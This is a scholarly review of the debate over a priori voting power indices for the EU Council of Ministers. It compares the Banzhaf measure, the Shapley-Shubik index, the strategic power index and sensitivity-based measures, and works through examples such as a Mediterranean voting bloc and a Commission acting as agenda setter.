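Holler and Widgrén (1999), in *Why Power Indices for Assessing European Union Decision-Making?*, compare choosing a voting rule to writing an incomplete contract. Such a contract leaves open much of what the parties will do because nobody can list all the circumstances in advance. They argue that power indices deal with incomplete contracts, while spatial models deal with complete ones, which specify what the parties will do in every circumstance. They therefore regard the complaints that the indices ignore preferences and the agenda setter as only partly valid.

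Lane and Berg (1999), in *Relevance of Voting Power*, also defend the indices as a tool for analysing constitutions. A constitution sets rules for combining members' choices into a collective decision without making anyone a dictator, and they think cooperative game theory is the best way to study the effects of these rules. König and Bräuninger (2000) also separate the choice of a voting rule from the choices members later make under it, but they consider both power indices and spatial models inadequate for the EU's complicated institutions.

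The defenders often call this the veil-of-ignorance argument, after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. The argument makes claims about both what designers can know and what information they should use.

In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (2000, published in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics* in 2001), Felsenthal and Machover stress how quickly preferences change. The Council's members are governments, whose party, policies and alliances all change, and they vote on very different subjects. Britain and Spain might take opposite positions on fishing but similar ones on something else. In a later paper, Felsenthal and Machover argue that nobody can reliably predict who will side with whom in the long term. A priori power is then the best estimate designers have of a member's average actual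 power, though Felsenthal and Machover do not claim that it is accurate.

This argument is persuasive for a treaty meant to last fifty years, but less so for one that governments expect to revise within ten. The governments of 1995 knew that some states paid more into the common budget than they received, and that Britain had resisted integration for two decades. Felsenthal and Machover give the fishing example but don't count how often alliances in the Council changed, so they have as little evidence on this point as their critics.

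The argument that designers should measure only the voting rule applies even when they know more about the member governments. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, which gives people the same rights without promising them the same success. Equal votes gave the four largest states equal power under the voting rule. Nobody expected those states to be equally influential, since influence also depends on diplomatic skill, political weight and how much each government cares about an issue.

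Suppose the negotiators had instead tried to equalise actual power. If Garrett and Tsebelis were right that Britain was isolated and the Benelux countries were close to the centre, Britain would have needed extra votes to make up for its unpopular opinions, and Belgium would have lost votes because its opinions were popular. A change of government in London could then have required a new treaty. Few people would accept such a constitution, even if the negotiators could predict everyone's preferences perfectly.

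In 1999, Garrett and Tsebelis replied to Lane and Berg and to Holler and Widgrén that assuming ignorance is not enough by itself to produce a number. The defenders assign equal probability to each possible state of the world, so their results depend heavily on how they divide up those states. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the 2ⁿ patterns of yes and no votes among n voters form a natural and finite list. They apply to it the principle of insufficient reason, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another.

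The veil of ignorance also justifies excluding less than Holler and Widgrén suggest. The Commission's right of proposal is as much a part of the constitution as the voting weights are, so neither ignorance nor fairness is a reason to leave it out.

### Influence or a share of the prize

Felsenthal and Machover spend much of their article arguing that both sides of the debate confuse two meanings of voting power. The first, which they call influence power or I-power, is a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. The second, prize power or P-power, is the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide. The Banzhaf measure quantifies I-power, and the Shapley–Shubik index quantifies P-power.

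James Coleman had already made the point in 1971, without using these names. His example of a vote with a real prize was a party convention that nominates a candidate, where the delegations that back the winner can expect rewards. Most votes give the winners nothing to share out. When the Council adopts an exhaust limit, for example, the limit applies in every member state, including those that voted against it.

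Prize power requires bargaining. The members of a coalition must agree in advance how to divide the prize and must be able to check that everyone has voted as promised, which is impossible if the ballot is secret. To predict the shares, an analyst needs a theory of how the bargaining ends, and no theory for more than two players has won general acceptance. Lloyd Shapley instead listed conditions that a reasonable theory should satisfy and proved that only one set of expected payoffs meets them. The Shapley–Shubik index is therefore only as convincing as those conditions. Felsenthal and Machover suspect that prize power may have no consistent mathematical form.

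Influence power depends on none of this. Each member votes for or against a proposal on its merits, and those who happen to agree end up on the same side. Felsenthal and Machover use a thought experiment from the philosopher Peter Morriss to show what the Banzhaf measure then means. Suppose you will gain £1 million if the Council of 1958 passes a proposal and lose £1 million if it does not. You know the voting rule but nothing about the members. The proposal has a 14/64 chance of passing, so on average you expect to lose £562,500. If France sells you its vote and you cast it in favour, the chance rises to 12/32 and your expected loss falls to £250,000. The vote is therefore worth £312,500 to you, which is France's Banzhaf measure of 0.3125 multiplied by the £1 million at stake, while Luxembourg's vote is worth nothing.

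Garrett and Tsebelis had called the faults of power indices congenital because the indices come from cooperative game theory, with its coalitions and binding agreements. The Shapley–Shubik index does come from cooperative game theory, but Penrose derived the Banzhaf measure from probability alone. Felsenthal and Machover blame the mistake partly on the order in which scholars discovered the literature. Most scholars believed that the subject began with Shapley and Shubik in 1954 and took Banzhaf's work for a variation on theirs. Lane and Berg made the same mistake while defending the indices. They spent much of their article arguing that the assumptions of cooperative game theory are realistic for the EU, an argument Felsenthal and Machover found unconvincing and unnecessary.

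The correction removes a bad argument against the Banzhaf measure, but Garrett and Tsebelis also made a better one, that the indices ignore the order of moves. That objection still applies, because a measure that comes from probability theory also ignores the order of moves.

Only influence power has an absolute size as well as a relative one. In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover gives the example of seven equal voters, who each have twenty times as much influence under simple majority as under unanimity.

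Machover adds that not everyone would prefer simple majority. A voter who expects to disagree with the others, as Margaret Thatcher did in Europe, is safer under unanimity. Here he partly concedes Garrett and Tsebelis's earlier argument that governments need some idea of future preferences to choose sensibly between institutions. The Banzhaf measure shows how much influence a rule gives a government, but whether the government should welcome that rule also depends on how often it expects to agree with the others.

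Other scholars have questioned whether the two kinds of power are as separate as Felsenthal and Machover believe. Holler and Nurmi report a result by František Turnovec that either formula can represent either kind. Both can express a member's expected payoff in a cooperative game or, without any game theory, the member's probability of being decisive. Machover accepts that the Shapley–Shubik index measures influence when the members' votes are strongly correlated, but he regards such correlation as information about the voters and so no longer a priori. The distinction is therefore more useful for separating two questions about power than for sorting formulas.

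Garrett and Tsebelis argued that only neighbours vote together, but they required only the yes voters to be neighbours and placed no such condition on the no voters. Felsenthal and Machover think this makes sense only for prize power, where the winners form a group and everyone else is left out. If governments vote for whichever policy is nearer, the no voters must be neighbours too, which rules out coalition 23456. This corrects Garrett and Tsebelis's condition but does not disprove their claim that central governments are pivotal more often.

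### Would four Mediterranean states vote as a bloc?

The sharpest exchange was over Lane and Mæland's 1995 calculation of what would happen if Italy, Spain, Greece and Portugal always voted together in the Council of 15. Separately, the four had Banzhaf indices of 0.112, 0.092, 0.059 and 0.059, which add up to 0.322 (Garrett and Tsebelis printed 0.332). As a bloc, they would have an index of only 0.247. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why these governments would ever vote as a bloc if doing so reduced their power, and took the result as evidence that the indices make no sense.

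If the index measured shares of a prize, the objection would be sound. Four partners who expect 32 per cent of the prize separately and 25 per cent together should stay apart. But Lane and Mæland were measuring influence, and the Banzhaf index gives only each member's share of the total influence in the Council. That total is not fixed. The Banzhaf measures show what happens to it:

| | Four states separate | Four states as a bloc |
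|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure of the four (sum, or bloc) | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| Banzhaf measures of the other eleven, summed | 0.686 | 1.085 |
| Total | 1.011 | 1.440 |
| Share of the total held by the four | 0.322 | 0.247 |

The bloc's share falls because the other members gain even more. The bloc has 28 votes and the other eleven states have 59, three short of the 62 needed, so nothing can pass without the bloc. But when it votes yes, the others need only 34 of their 59 votes, and close results become much more common. If every voter tosses a coin, the probability that a proposal passes rises from 7.8 to 17.8 per cent. The other eleven are therefore pivotal more often too. Felsenthal and Machover see no reason for the four to mind this, as long as they have enough influence themselves.

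Felsenthal and Machover also warn against concluding that the four gain because 0.355 is more than 0.325. The Banzhaf measures are probabilities of events that can happen together, since Italy and Spain can both be pivotal in the same vote. Their sum is therefore not the probability of anything, and does not represent the four states' joint influence before they formed the bloc.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, propose a better test. Italy and Portugal would still be separate countries with different interests, so the four would need a rule for deciding how the bloc votes. Joining is worthwhile for a state if it has more influence over the Council through the bloc than it had alone. To affect the result, it must be pivotal inside the bloc at a moment when the bloc is pivotal in the Council. With independent votes, the probability of this is

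(Banzhaf measure inside the bloc) × (Banzhaf measure of the bloc in the Council)

Suppose each of the four has one vote inside the bloc, and the bloc votes yes if at least three of them vote yes. A state is pivotal inside the bloc when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which has a probability of 3/8. Its influence over the Council is 3/8 × 0.355, or 0.133. Italy had 0.113 alone, Spain 0.093, and Greece and Portugal 0.059 each, so all four gain. If the bloc votes yes only when all four do, each state's influence is 1/8 × 0.355, or 0.044, and all four lose.

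Whether the bloc is a good idea thus depends on its internal rule, and can't be determined from the figures 0.247 and 0.355. In general, a bloc can benefit all its members even if its Banzhaf measure is lower than the sum of theirs, and can harm them even if it is higher. Garrett and Tsebelis's objection therefore fails, but their question about why states form blocs still matters in practice. Real allies usually have interests in common, while the calculation assumes that the four agree with one another no more often than they would by chance. Felsenthal and Machover accept that states would use information about shared interests if they had it, and offer the a priori result as a baseline for judging its effect.

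### A benchmark for actual power

The same idea underlies their answer to anyone who cares only about actual power. They say actual power combines the power a member gets from the voting rule with the power it gains or loses through the members' preferences and alliances. To measure that gain or loss, an analyst needs to know how much power each member would have from the rule alone.

In the critics' example of seven governments on a line, preferences raise each central government's share from 1/7 to 1/5 and lower each of the others' to 1/10. Without the a priori figure of 1/7, no one could tell whether a government is weak because of its votes or because of its opinions, and a reformer can change only the votes.

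Felsenthal and Machover conclude that any theory of actual power should give the a priori result when nobody knows anything about the voters. They show that the strategic power index of Steunenberg and his colleagues meets this condition, since under suitably symmetric assumptions it equals the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant. They also admit that nobody had yet found a practical way to measure actual power, because data on preferences are rarely accurate enough.

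Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, goes further, drawing on an article written with Holler. Power is an ability to bring about outcomes, which people can have without wanting to use it. A slave who always wants what the master wants will always get it, but has no power. Braham and Holler conclude that preferences do not belong in a measure of power, and that an index containing them measures something else. On this view, a central government that often gets its way because others agree with it is successful but not necessarily powerful. Napel and Widgrén (2005) strongly disagreed in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*.

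The benchmark is useful even to people who side with Napel and Widgrén, but it must include the whole constitution. If it leaves out the Commission's right of proposal, the analyst will wrongly attribute the effects of that right to preferences or diplomacy rather than to the treaty.

### Can a composite voting game represent a proposer?

Felsenthal and Machover answered the complaint about procedures by arguing that the distribution of power inside the Council is worth knowing even if the Council is only one of several institutions. This is reasonable when governments are negotiating over voting weights and everything else stays the same, but it assumes that the Commission's right of proposal does not itself help some governments more than others.

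They also denied that the theory is limited to one institution. A composite voting game joins several voting rules into one. The Council and Parliament each vote under their own rule, and a further rule combines the two results, for instance by requiring both to approve. Very complicated procedures can be modelled this way. The model may also need to allow for abstention, which counts as a no in the Council under qualified majority and as a yes under unanimity, but is a separate third choice in Parliament. Others had already modelled several institutions together. König and Bräuninger (1997) applied indices to a range of EU procedures, and Bilal and Hosli cite two further studies from 1997 that included the Commission and Parliament and found that the Council was still the dominant institution.

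A composite game can represent whose agreement is necessary. We can test whether it can also represent who makes the proposal by adding the Commission to the earlier example of seven governments, as an eighth voter. A proposal now needs the Commission's consent as well as five governments' votes. The Commission wants more integration than any government, and the status quo is at 1. Under one treaty, the Commission writes the text and the Council accepts or rejects it. Under a second treaty, the roles are reversed.

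| Treaty | Commission's Banzhaf measure | Each government's Banzhaf measure | Policy outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission writes, Council accepts or rejects | 29/128 = 0.227 | 15/128 = 0.117 | just short of 5 |
| Council writes, Commission accepts or rejects | 29/128 = 0.227 | 15/128 = 0.117 | 3 |

The Commission is pivotal in the 29 patterns where at least five governments vote yes. Each government is pivotal in the 15 patterns where the Commission and exactly four of the other six governments vote yes. These numbers are the same under both treaties because the same combinations of yes votes pass a law. But on Garrett and Tsebelis's assumptions about bargaining, the policy differs between the treaties by two points on the scale.

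Composite games can capture some differences between procedures. Under consultation, for example, a unanimous Council can amend the Commission's proposal. If the analyst treats this as a right to pass laws without the Commission's consent, the Commission's measure falls to 28/128 and each government's rises to 16/128. But Felsenthal and Machover define a decision rule only by which patterns of yes and no votes pass a proposal and which defeat it. The proposal already exists when the voting starts, so no such rule can distinguish its author from someone who can only accept or reject it.

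In their 2003 paper, Felsenthal and Machover add that the Council's voting rule matters well before the final vote. While governments amend a text, they keep checking informally how much support it has, and each check is like a vote under the qualified majority rule. This is plausible and explains why voting weights might matter in a body that seldom votes, but it does not explain how the Commission's control over the text affects the result.

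### The replies of 2001

The journal printed two replies to Felsenthal and Machover in the same issue. In *Even More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis (2001) still rejected the indices. Felsenthal and Machover later grouped this rejoinder with the two articles of 1999, as making the same complaint that a priori power is useless because it relies on unrealistic assumptions about voters and procedures and ignores evidence of how they actually behave. Felsenthal and Machover again replied that the measure is meant for judging constitutions, not for describing daily politics. They also offered composite games again in response to the point about agenda setting, which did not adequately answer this objection, the critics' best.

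Holler (2001), himself one of the defenders, replied in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, which shares its title with the article he was answering. He doubted that it was useful to argue over whether power indices belong to game theory. He also defended the model behind the Shapley–Shubik index, in which members join a coalition in random order, as a way to represent preferences behind a veil of ignorance. Felsenthal and Machover had dismissed this model, noting that Shapley and Shubik themselves called it "just a convenient conceptual device".

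Holler also defended his own public good index, which Felsenthal and Machover had described as an incoherent mixture of the two kinds of power. The index counts only minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any member left, and gives each voter a share according to how many it belongs to. Holler maintained that it measures influence. He accepted that larger coalitions form, but argued that they should not count towards a member's power because some of their members contribute nothing to a result that everyone enjoys.

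Machover had already objected to this reasoning. If everyone benefits from a decision and one person's benefit does not reduce another's, the members have no reason to exclude anybody, and so no reason to favour minimal coalitions. The index can also give a voter with more votes less power. Holler and Nurmi discuss a body whose members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with 51 needed to pass a proposal. The member with 20 votes scores lower on the index than those with 15, because it belongs to two minimal winning coalitions and each of them belongs to three.

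The defenders agreed that a constitution should be judged without considering its members' preferences, but they disagreed about which index to use. This mattered to designers because the defenders were recommending different numbers. Felsenthal and Machover had the clearest case, since the Banzhaf measure can be read directly as a probability and does not depend on a theory of bargaining. Their case covers only the voting on a proposal after someone has written it.

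## A middle position: indices built on bargaining models

The Banzhaf measure can assign the same power to a player who writes a proposal and a player who can only block it. Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt accepted this criticism in their 1999 article but did not give up on indices. Their strategic power index accounts for the order of moves and the right to propose. It also includes preferences, but averages over many possible combinations of them, so the result depends mainly on the rules.

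### Power as closeness to the outcome

One of their examples has a Commission and a Council of five governments that must be unanimous. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg returned to it in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (2011), when they defended the index. All six players must agree to any change, so the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are 1/6 for each of them. But only the Commission can write a proposal. Suppose the status quo lies far to the left, and the Commission's ideal point lies between that of the leftmost government and those of the other four. All five governments prefer the Commission's ideal point to the status quo, so the Commission proposes it and gets exactly what it wants. The model does not allow the governments to amend the proposal, but they could not agree on an amendment anyway, because the leftmost government would want to move the policy left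 and the others would want to move it right.

The example also illustrates what Schmidtchen and Steunenberg call an aggregation bias. Adding up the governments' values gives the Council 5/6 and the Commission 1/6, although neither can act without the other. This is a weaker objection, since Felsenthal and Machover had themselves warned against such sums. Treating the Council as a single voter gives each institution 1/2, but the Commission's value still does not reflect its role in writing the text.

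To calculate the strategic power index, the analyst draws an ideal point for each player and a status quo at random, and works out what policy the procedure will produce if everyone acts rationally and foresees the later moves. The analyst then measures how far the policy is from each player's ideal point, and repeats this for all possible draws. If Dᵢ is player i's average distance from the outcome, and D₀ is the average distance of a powerless player, the index is

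Sᵢ = 1 − Dᵢ / D₀

The powerless player has random preferences over the same range as everyone else but takes no part in the game. It will sometimes like the outcome by chance, so the index measures only how much better the other players do. A player who always gets its ideal policy scores 1, and one who does no better than the powerless player scores 0.

Steunenberg and his colleagues applied the index to the consultation and cooperation procedures. They placed policies on a line and assumed that each ideal point and the status quo were equally likely to lie anywhere on it, independently of one another. A smaller game with the same assumptions can be solved by hand. The Commission makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a single government, and the line runs from 0 to 1. Three situations are equally likely:

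- The status quo lies between the two ideal points. The players want to move policy in opposite directions, so nothing changes.
- The Commission's ideal point lies between the status quo and the government's. The Commission proposes its own ideal point and the government accepts.
- The government's ideal point lies between the status quo and the Commission's. The government will accept a move of up to twice its own distance from the status quo. Half the time this is far enough for the Commission to get its ideal point, and otherwise the Commission proposes the limit.

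The average distance from the outcome is 1/8 for the Commission, 5/24 for the government and 37/120 for a powerless player. The Commission's strategic index is therefore 22/37 (0.59) and the government's is 12/37 (0.32). Both have a Banzhaf measure of 1/2, because each can block a change. The strategic index therefore reflects the advantage of writing the proposal.

Garrett and Tsebelis considered the new index an improvement but objected to its assumption that every government's ideal point was equally likely to fall anywhere. They did not believe that preferences were random, so they thought this a damaging simplification. Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, answered that the calculation could easily be repeated with more realistic distributions. They were right, but they also showed that realistic distributions create a worse problem for the index.

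### What Felsenthal and Machover's theorem shows

Felsenthal and Machover welcomed the strategic index because they believed it generalised the Banzhaf measure. To prove the connection, they assumed that nobody knows anything about the players' preferences. Each player's ideal point is independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere in the policy space. The same is true of the proposal and the status quo, except that these two must differ. The space must also be symmetric, like a circle or the surface of a sphere, so that no position is more central than another.

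By symmetry, each voter's ideal point is closer to the proposal than to the status quo with probability one half, independently of the other voters. The votes are therefore distributed like fair coin tosses, even though every voter votes according to a definite preference.

Let R be the expected distance from a voter's ideal point to the farther option, and r the expected distance to the nearer one. A voter on the winning side gets the nearer option, and a voter on the losing side gets the farther one. Penrose had shown that a voter with Banzhaf measure ψᵢ is on the winning side with probability (1 + ψᵢ)/2. The voter's expected distance from the outcome is therefore

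Dᵢ = R(1 − ψᵢ)/2 + r(1 + ψᵢ)/2

For a powerless voter, ψᵢ is zero and the distance is (R + r)/2. Putting both distances into the definition of the index gives

Sᵢ = ψᵢ (R − r)/(R + r)

The strategic index is thus the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant that depends only on the shape of the policy space. If there are two possible policies, r is zero and the two measures are equal. On a circle, with distances measured in a straight line, the constant is 4/π − 1, or about 0.27. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, it is 1/5.

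Felsenthal and Machover say this result vindicates the Banzhaf measure. The result does answer one common complaint, that the coin-toss model treats governments as if they had no preferences, because governments with firm preferences produce the same pattern of votes if the analyst has no idea what those preferences are.

But the theorem does not account for agenda setting, because it assumes that the proposal is random. In the game between the Commission and one government, the Commission chooses its proposal after considering its own ideal point, the government's and the status quo. If the proposal is random instead, both players have a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 and the same strategic index, about 0.14 on a circle, and the Commission's advantage disappears. Napel and Widgrén made this objection in 2002, adding that the theorem was not very surprising. The American political scientist Douglas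 Rae had studied how often voters get the result they voted for, and his measure was already known to equal one half plus half the Banzhaf measure. An index based on distance from the outcome measures something similar.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg also agree that the theorem removes the strategic part of their index. Machover had replied that the voting rule and the players' motives are separate parts of their model, so removing the motives leaves the Banzhaf measure. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg answered that the motives also determine what the agenda setter proposes. They are right, so the theorem is useful only for bodies whose members vote on proposals that come from outside and do not depend on the members' preferences.

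The theorem also depends on the space being symmetric. On a line from 0 to 1, if the midpoint between the two options is at 0.3, each voter has a 30 per cent chance of preferring the option on the left. The votes are then not fair coin tosses, and they are correlated when the analyst does not know where the midpoint lies. Steunenberg and his colleagues used a line, so the theorem would not apply exactly to their model even if the proposals were random.

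### Success, luck and power

The British political theorist Brian Barry asked in 1980 whether it was better to be powerful or lucky. According to *power and luck* (2012), a critique of his approach, he defined an individual's power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction that individual desires. People can also get what they want without having any power, because others want the same thing or because of chance. Barry summed this up in a formula:

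success = luck + decisiveness

In Barry's terms, success is the probability of getting the result one wants, luck is the probability of getting it without trying, and decisiveness is the difference that one's own efforts make. If each member of the 1958 Council had voted by coin toss, France would have got the result it voted for 65.6 per cent of the time. Luck accounts for 50 per cent, so France's decisiveness was 15.6 per cent. Luxembourg would have succeeded 50 per cent of the time, entirely by luck. Felsenthal and Machover point out that Barry's decisiveness is exactly half the Banzhaf measure, although Barry had dismissed the Banzhaf index as a "gimmick".

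Steunenberg and his colleagues knew Barry's argument and tried to remove luck from their index by averaging over many combinations of preferences and comparing each player with a powerless one. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, Napel and Widgrén (2003) replied that average distance from the outcome measures average success, and that averaging removes luck only under special assumptions.

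They illustrate this with a group of boys who decide what to do each afternoon. The leader makes a proposal, and the others accept or reject it by majority vote. The leader's little brother comes along but has no vote. Because the brothers often like the same things, the little brother is closer to the outcome on average than the boys who can vote, and so has a higher strategic index. Likewise, in the game with the Commission and one government, a bystander who always shared the Commission's ideal point would have the Commission's index of 0.59, despite having no part in the decision.

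Napel and Widgrén had given a more formal example in 2002. Three voters choose by majority among policies at −1, 0 and 1, and the status quo is 0. Voter 1 always wants 0, while the other two are equally likely to want any of the three policies. The status quo survives unless voters 2 and 3 both want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two of the nine possible cases. Voter 1's average distance from the outcome is 2/9, and the others' is 4/9 each. A powerless player equally likely to want any of the three policies would have an average distance of 20/27, which gives voter 1 an index of 0.7 and the others 0.4. If voter 1 loses its vote and the status quo wins ties, every outcome stays the same, so voter 1 still has the highest index.

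The index can be negative. Suppose that all the voters but one share an ideal point between 0 and 1, and the last voter's ideal point is always the mirror image of theirs (0.8 when theirs is 0.2). The majority always gets its way, so the last voter's average distance from the outcome is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for a powerless player with independent preferences. Its index is therefore −1/2. A negative value makes sense for a measure of success, since the voter does worse than it would by chance, but not for a measure of power, which can't fall below zero.

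Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that all these examples depend on information about preferences that a constitutional analysis should leave out. If every ideal point is independent and equally likely to be anywhere, nobody has a brother in the Commission, and a player without influence always scores zero. This defends the index well as a measure of a priori power, but not as the single method they recommend for studying both a priori and actual power. Once the analysis includes the real similarities between governments, a government can score higher because it shares the views of powerful players. Luxembourg in 1958 is a plausible case, because its views were close to those of Belgium and the Netherlands. In 2002, Steunenberg and Schmidtchen had suggested comparing each player with its own powerless counterpart, which Napel and Widgrén thought would solve some of these problems.

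### Power as sensitivity

Napel and Widgrén's alternative is to ask how the outcome would change if a player wanted something slightly different. If x is the policy that the game produces and λᵢ is player i's ideal point, then the player's power in a particular situation is

∂x / ∂λᵢ

This is the ratio of the policy's movement to a small change in the player's ideal point, while everyone else's preferences stay the same. The little brother scores zero, since the group would do the same thing whatever he wanted. In a three-member committee that decides by simple majority, the policy is the middle member's ideal point. If that point moves slightly, the policy moves by the same amount, so the middle member has a power of 1 and the other two have none.

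Napel and Widgrén average this sensitivity over all possible situations, so that institutions can be compared before anyone knows the members' preferences. Up to a constant factor, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik formulas are special cases in which the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection and the analyst assigns probabilities directly to the votes. Analysts can therefore use the same method with or without preferences.

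Their main example is an agenda setter who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to five voters and needs four of their votes. The status quo is 0, and all the ideal points are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The pivotal voter is the one with the second-lowest ideal point, whose vote is the hardest the agenda setter needs to win. If twice that ideal point is at least as high as the agenda setter's own, the agenda setter gets its favourite policy. This happens 62.5 per cent of the time, and the policy then moves one for one with the agenda setter's ideal point. In the other 37.5 per cent, the outcome is twice the pivotal voter's ideal point, so it moves two units for each unit that ideal point moves.

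The agenda setter's expected power is thus 0.625. Each voter has a 7.5 per cent chance of being the one whose preference matters, and the effect in that case is 2, so its expected power is 0.15. If the five voters act as a single player with the pivotal voter's ideal point, their power is 0.75, slightly more than the agenda setter's. Later studies applied the method to the actual Council, with its unequal weights.

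All three measures can be compared in the game between the Commission and one government. The Commission gets its ideal point half the time, with an effect of 1. The government's preference matters one-sixth of the time, with an effect of 2.

| | Commission | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf measure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strategic power index | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Expected sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.33 |

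The last two rows are similar, and both put the Commission ahead. In this game, the dispute about success and power makes little difference as long as preferences are independent, but it matters much more if an analyst adds real preferences. The bystander who shares the Commission's views still has a strategic index of 0.59, but a sensitivity of zero.

Sensitivity also has a weakness, because it can be high for a player who gains nothing. By this measure, the government's power is greatest when the Commission proposes the most that the government will accept. The government is then indifferent between the proposal and the status quo, so the agreement leaves it no better off. The Commission takes the whole benefit, yet its sensitivity is zero because a slightly more ambitious Commission could get no more. A government would learn more from the distances about whether a procedure serves its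 interests. Napel and Widgrén also consider larger changes in preferences and direct changes in a player's action, and do not claim that small changes are always the right choice. A designer who uses their method must therefore choose which hypothetical change to measure.

### Can power depend on preferences at all?

Braham and Holler (2005) argued that preferences do not belong in a measure of power, a view that rules out both of the new measures. They called it the "core theorem" of power measurement, though they acknowledged that it is a conceptual claim, not a mathematical result. The claim excludes only the preferences of the player whose power the analyst is measuring. They set aside the question of whether to include other players' preferences.

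In a voting body with three members, A can pass a proposal with the support of either B or C, while B and C cannot pass anything without A. The Banzhaf measures are 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. If A can offer B or C a tiny share of the gains and go to the other if the first refuses, a rational player accepts, because a tiny share is better than nothing. Napel and Widgrén concluded that B and C have practically no power. Braham and Holler replied that B and C can still refuse, and that being unwilling to refuse is different from being unable to.

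Their example is Robinson Crusoe with a laptop, on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He hates Wagner and will never watch the opera, but he is able to. Saying that he can't because he doesn't want to would repeat the mistake of Bruno, a boy in a Lewis Carroll story, who says he can learn more if he likes, "but I can't if I don't like!"

Crusoe's dislike might be so strong that he cannot even want to watch the opera. Braham and Holler answer this objection by saying that the opera is then no longer one of his options, so the analyst should remove it from the description of the game before measuring anyone's power. They also warn against confusing having power with using it. Salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and the US Congress has the power to override a presidential veto even if the president never vetoes a bill.

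This is a strong argument against calling someone powerless merely because they choose not to act. It is weaker against a measure that averages over many possible preferences, which does not require a player to have used its power in any particular case. Braham and Holler's conclusion also depends on defining power only as an ability. But Barry's definition mentions the direction a person desires, and Max Weber defined power as the chance of realising one's own will even against resistance.

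Napel and Widgrén's reply, *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, concentrates on interactions in which people anticipate one another. What a player can achieve depends on how others respond, which depends on what they think the player wants. Their example is the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. What he could buy with his oil money and achieve politically depended on what the United States believed he would do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. When his aims appeared to change, the American response changed, and so did his options. A player's preferences can therefore affect its abilities through others' expectations, a possibility that Braham and Holler's rule does not allow for.

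Napel and Widgrén also distinguish between whether someone has power and how much they have. Plutonium and the xenon isotope used in hospital lung scans can both cause cancer, but plutonium is far more dangerous. A measure of how much power a player has must weight the situations in which the player could make a difference, and Napel and Widgrén think likely situations should count for more than unlikely ones. In their view, a situation that could never arise among rational players should count for nothing. Their real disagreement with Braham and Holler is over this last step, because it gives no weight to B's and C's ability to refuse A's offer.

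Napel and Widgrén also reject a sharp line between a phobia and a strong dislike. Someone with claustrophobia and someone determined to get more exercise may both always take the stairs. Braham and Holler would remove the lift from the first person's options but keep it among the second's, although fear and dislike differ only by degree. Napel and Widgrén recall that David Hume felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the law as from one in chains.

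The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Napel and Widgrén accept that power concerns outcomes, not players' satisfaction with them, and that preference-free measures suit large elections in which voters have little chance to outguess each other. They suspect that Braham and Holler were really objecting to the link between power and satisfaction in the index of Steunenberg and his colleagues. Braham and Holler continued the exchange later that year in *Power and Preferences Again* (2005).

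### Which measure should a designer want?

In their 2011 defence, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg challenge the search for a single correct meaning of power. They think a definition should be judged by how useful it is for a particular question, and they doubt that a designer needs to know what players could do if they acted against their own interests.

They give the example of three legislators who vote in turn on a pay rise, which needs two votes. Each wants the rise but would prefer to vote against it, to please the voters at home. The first legislator votes against, knowing that the other two will then have to vote in favour to get the rise. All three have equal votes and a Banzhaf measure of 1/2, but the first gets the rise without having to vote for it. Braham and Holler could reply that the order of voting belongs to the rules, so a preference-free measure might include it. But voting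 first is an advantage here only because of what the legislators want, and with different preferences it might be better to vote last.

Other scholars have questioned whether power should be the main concern. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg cite Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano, who argue that success is a better basis for choosing a voting rule when a committee can only accept or reject outside proposals. Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2024), in *Voting Rules and Voting Success in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, study success for its own sake, asking which of several voting methods best serves a particular voter when there are more than two options. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* argues that a measure of voting power should give partial credit for contributions that were not decisive. It compares voters in a lopsided majority to two assassins who shoot the same victim at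 the same moment. Neither made the difference, but both helped cause the death.

If votes are fair coin tosses, it does not matter whether a designer chooses success or decisiveness. A voter's success is then (1 + ψᵢ)/2, so any rule that increases one also increases the other. But the two can conflict when members tend to agree. Suppose that each of seven governments supports a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others:

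| Rule | Probability that a government is pivotal | Probability that it gets the result it votes for |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (4 of 7) | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Unanimity (7 of 7) | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Under unanimity, a single refusal defeats a proposal, so each government is often pivotal, but the governments also often fail to get what nearly all of them want. A designer would choose unanimity to make each member as decisive as possible, but simple majority to give members the results they vote for.

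## Is it legitimate to treat every pattern of votes as equally likely?

Success and decisiveness conflict only when votes do not behave like fair coin tosses, so it matters whether an analyst may assume that they do. The usual justification for this assumption is the principle of insufficient reason, under which possibilities are equally probable if there is no reason to favour any of them. In *The voting power approach*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) trace the principle to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars conjectandi* of 1713, though many writers credit it to Laplace.

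Each index applies the principle to a different set of possibilities. The Banzhaf measure applies it to the 2ⁿ patterns of yes and no votes, the Shapley–Shubik index to the n! orders in which members can join a coalition, and the strategic power index to positions on a policy line.

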